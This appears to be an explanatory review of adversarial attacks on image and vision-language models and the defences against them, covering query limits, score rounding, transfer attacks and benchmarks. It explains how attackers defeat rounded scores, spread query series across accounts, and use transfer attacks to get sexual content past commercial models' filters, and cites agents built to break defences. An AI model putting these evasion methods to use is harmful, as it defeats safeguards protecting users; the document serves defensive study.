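| Targeted, with scores (Square Attack, average) | 4,584 | 3.2 days |
| Targeted, label only (Ilyas and colleagues, median) | 2.7 million | 5.1 years |

A limit that looks strict in the AI Exchange's example would delay an untargeted attacker by only an afternoon. Some products, such as cars, cannot use a strict limit because they have to process every frame. The door camera could count attempts instead of frames and ask for a key card after five failures.

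Hiding the model's scores forces the attacker to use a label-only attack, which needs far more queries. Rounding the scores helps less. In the four-pixel example, an attacker measured the gradient by setting pixel 1 to 0.61 and then to 0.59. The probability of "cat" was 0.415 at the first value and 0.410 at the second, and rounding to two decimals turns both into 0.41. But the attacker can take larger steps. At 0.70 and 0.50, the rounded probabilities are 0.44 and 0.39, which give a gradient of −0.60, close to the true −0.59. The AI Exchange also notes that some users, such as doctors who use a model to support a diagnosis, need the scores.

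Query attacks involve sending many similar pictures, which the operator can look for. The AI Exchange recommends comparing pictures over a longer period, since an attacker can hide the series among unrelated requests. An attacker can also spread the series over several accounts. The method works better for a service that accepts uploads than for a door camera, which receives nearly identical pictures of the same residents every day.

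The AI Exchange particularly emphasises limiting what a wrong output can trigger. A door could require a key card as well as a recognised face, and a car could check its cameras against radar before braking hard. Such measures work even if the developer doesn't know how the attacker fooled the model. They fail if the attacker can defeat both checks, for example by stealing a key card as well as fooling the face recognition.

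Checking a claim against other information can also limit the harm, but only if the model makes the claim itself. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) studies pictures made so that a vision-language model interprets them differently from people. In one example, readers see a headline about the death of a billionaire, but the chatbot Grok identifies the picture as a photograph of Elon Musk. When asked about the death, Grok rejects the story because nothing else supports it. When asked only who is in the picture, it answers "Elon Musk", and readers who see that answer next to the headline may believe Musk has died.

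### Which attackers each defence stops

The table applies to attackers who try to mislead the model through its input. A query attacker searches on the product itself.

| Defence | White-box attacker | Query attacker | Transfer attacker | Effect of a targeted goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Partial protection, within the trained limit | Partial, within the trained limit | Often better than against a white-box attacker | Fewer attacks succeed |
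| Certified defence | Full protection for certified pictures, within the proven limit | Same | Same | None |
| Input validation | Weak if the attacker knows the check | Weak, since the attacker can test against it | Some, especially against patches | Little |
| Rate limit | None | Delay | None | Longer delay |
| Hidden scores | None | More queries needed | None | More queries still |
| Detection of query series | None | May expose the search | None | More queries to detect |
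| Limits on what an error triggers | Less harm | Less harm | Less harm | Depends on which errors are harmful |

Rate limits, hidden scores and detection of query series act on the traffic between the attacker and the product. A transfer attacker can run a million gradient steps on a surrogate and send the operator only the finished picture. Q is then zero in the formula for the delay, so changing r has no effect. The AI Exchange omits these three controls from its list for transfer attacks. They don't stop a white-box attacker either, for the same reason, since that attacker has the target itself. The controls do help if the attacker first has to query the product to train the surrogate.

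Zhang and colleagues tested a simple transfer attack. They ran ordinary projected gradient descent on public CLIP models and used the resulting images against commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to change whom a model recognised or to get sexual content past its filter, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the task and the model. A real attacker could also test several images privately and publish only the one that works, which takes a few queries.

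The attacker's goal changes how much some defences help, but it never makes a useless defence useful. RobustBench tests its CIFAR-10 models with untargeted attacks, so its robust accuracy is a conservative estimate for an operator who fears only one particular error. A certificate rules out every wrong answer, so the attacker's goal makes no difference to it. The goal matters most for defences that limit the consequences of an error. For example, a door that opens only if the model answers "resident" protects the landlord against an attacker who can only turn "stranger" into "nobody".

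### Whether defences are improving

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a decade of research has brought slow progress even on small perturbations of images, a problem they call "largely unsolved". They consider it one of the easiest problems in the field to study because the attacker's goal is clear, the perturbation has a numerical size limit, and testers only have to count wrong labels. Even so, researchers often overestimated their defences because they tested them with weak attacks.

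Their main concern is that research has moved on to language models, where progress is harder to measure. Some of the reasons for this difficulty also apply to models that take images as input. The models researchers use to judge free-text answers make mistakes. Companies change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat a test on the same version. A commercial product may combine a model with filters, and an outsider cannot tell which part stopped an attack.

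Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones, which are bound to look messier. Another is that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such safeguards protect users in practice, but argue that complex and secret systems prevent rigorous testing. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They reply that defending against typical attacks is different from defending against the worst possible attack, and that they see hardly any improvement against the latter.

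The RobustBench figures partly contradict the claim of slow progress. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy in the table rose from 59.53% for work published in 2019 to 73.71% in 2024. On ImageNet, it rose from 29.22% in October 2019 to 59.56% in February 2023, but the current record is only 0.12 points higher. Models have therefore improved on this narrow problem, though progress seems to have slowed.

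*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes a model that makes random choices and reaches 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training. The previous best for a randomised model under the same test was 71.29%. The new figure is also above RobustBench's record, but the two are not comparable because RobustBench excludes randomised models unless they come with a proof. The test sensibly averaged each gradient over 20 random draws, but an attack designed for this model could still lower the figure.

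*Auto-ART* (2026) also supports the complaint about measurement. It cites a finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, can obscure its gradients under some settings, so even an established defence may look better than it is.

Jung and Szyller showed that a network with respectable average robustness can give some pictures almost no protection. They took training pictures close to a decision boundary, labelled each with its runner-up class, and trained a defended network on a set in which these pictures made up 1%. Perturbations within 8/255 restored the original label on 91.10% of the planted pictures that the network had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of normal pictures. The comparison is uneven, because a planted picture still looks like its original class and should be easy to push back. The experiment also doesn't show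 how many poorly protected pictures a normal training set produces.

Checking old defences is also slow. For their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on defences with public code, spent a few hours on each, and could reproduce only 46. Outdated software and missing instructions caused most of the failures.

AI agents may speed up the work of tailoring attacks to each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether an agent can read a paper and its code and then break the defence without help. In the benchmark's first version, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. In a later version, a group of agents together broke 37% of them, and 87% of a set of simplified exercises. The models named there include Claude Opus 4, from 2025, so current agents would probably do better. RobustBench relies on a fixed set of attacks partly because tailored ones take researchers so long,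 and agents that could write them reliably would remove that obstacle.
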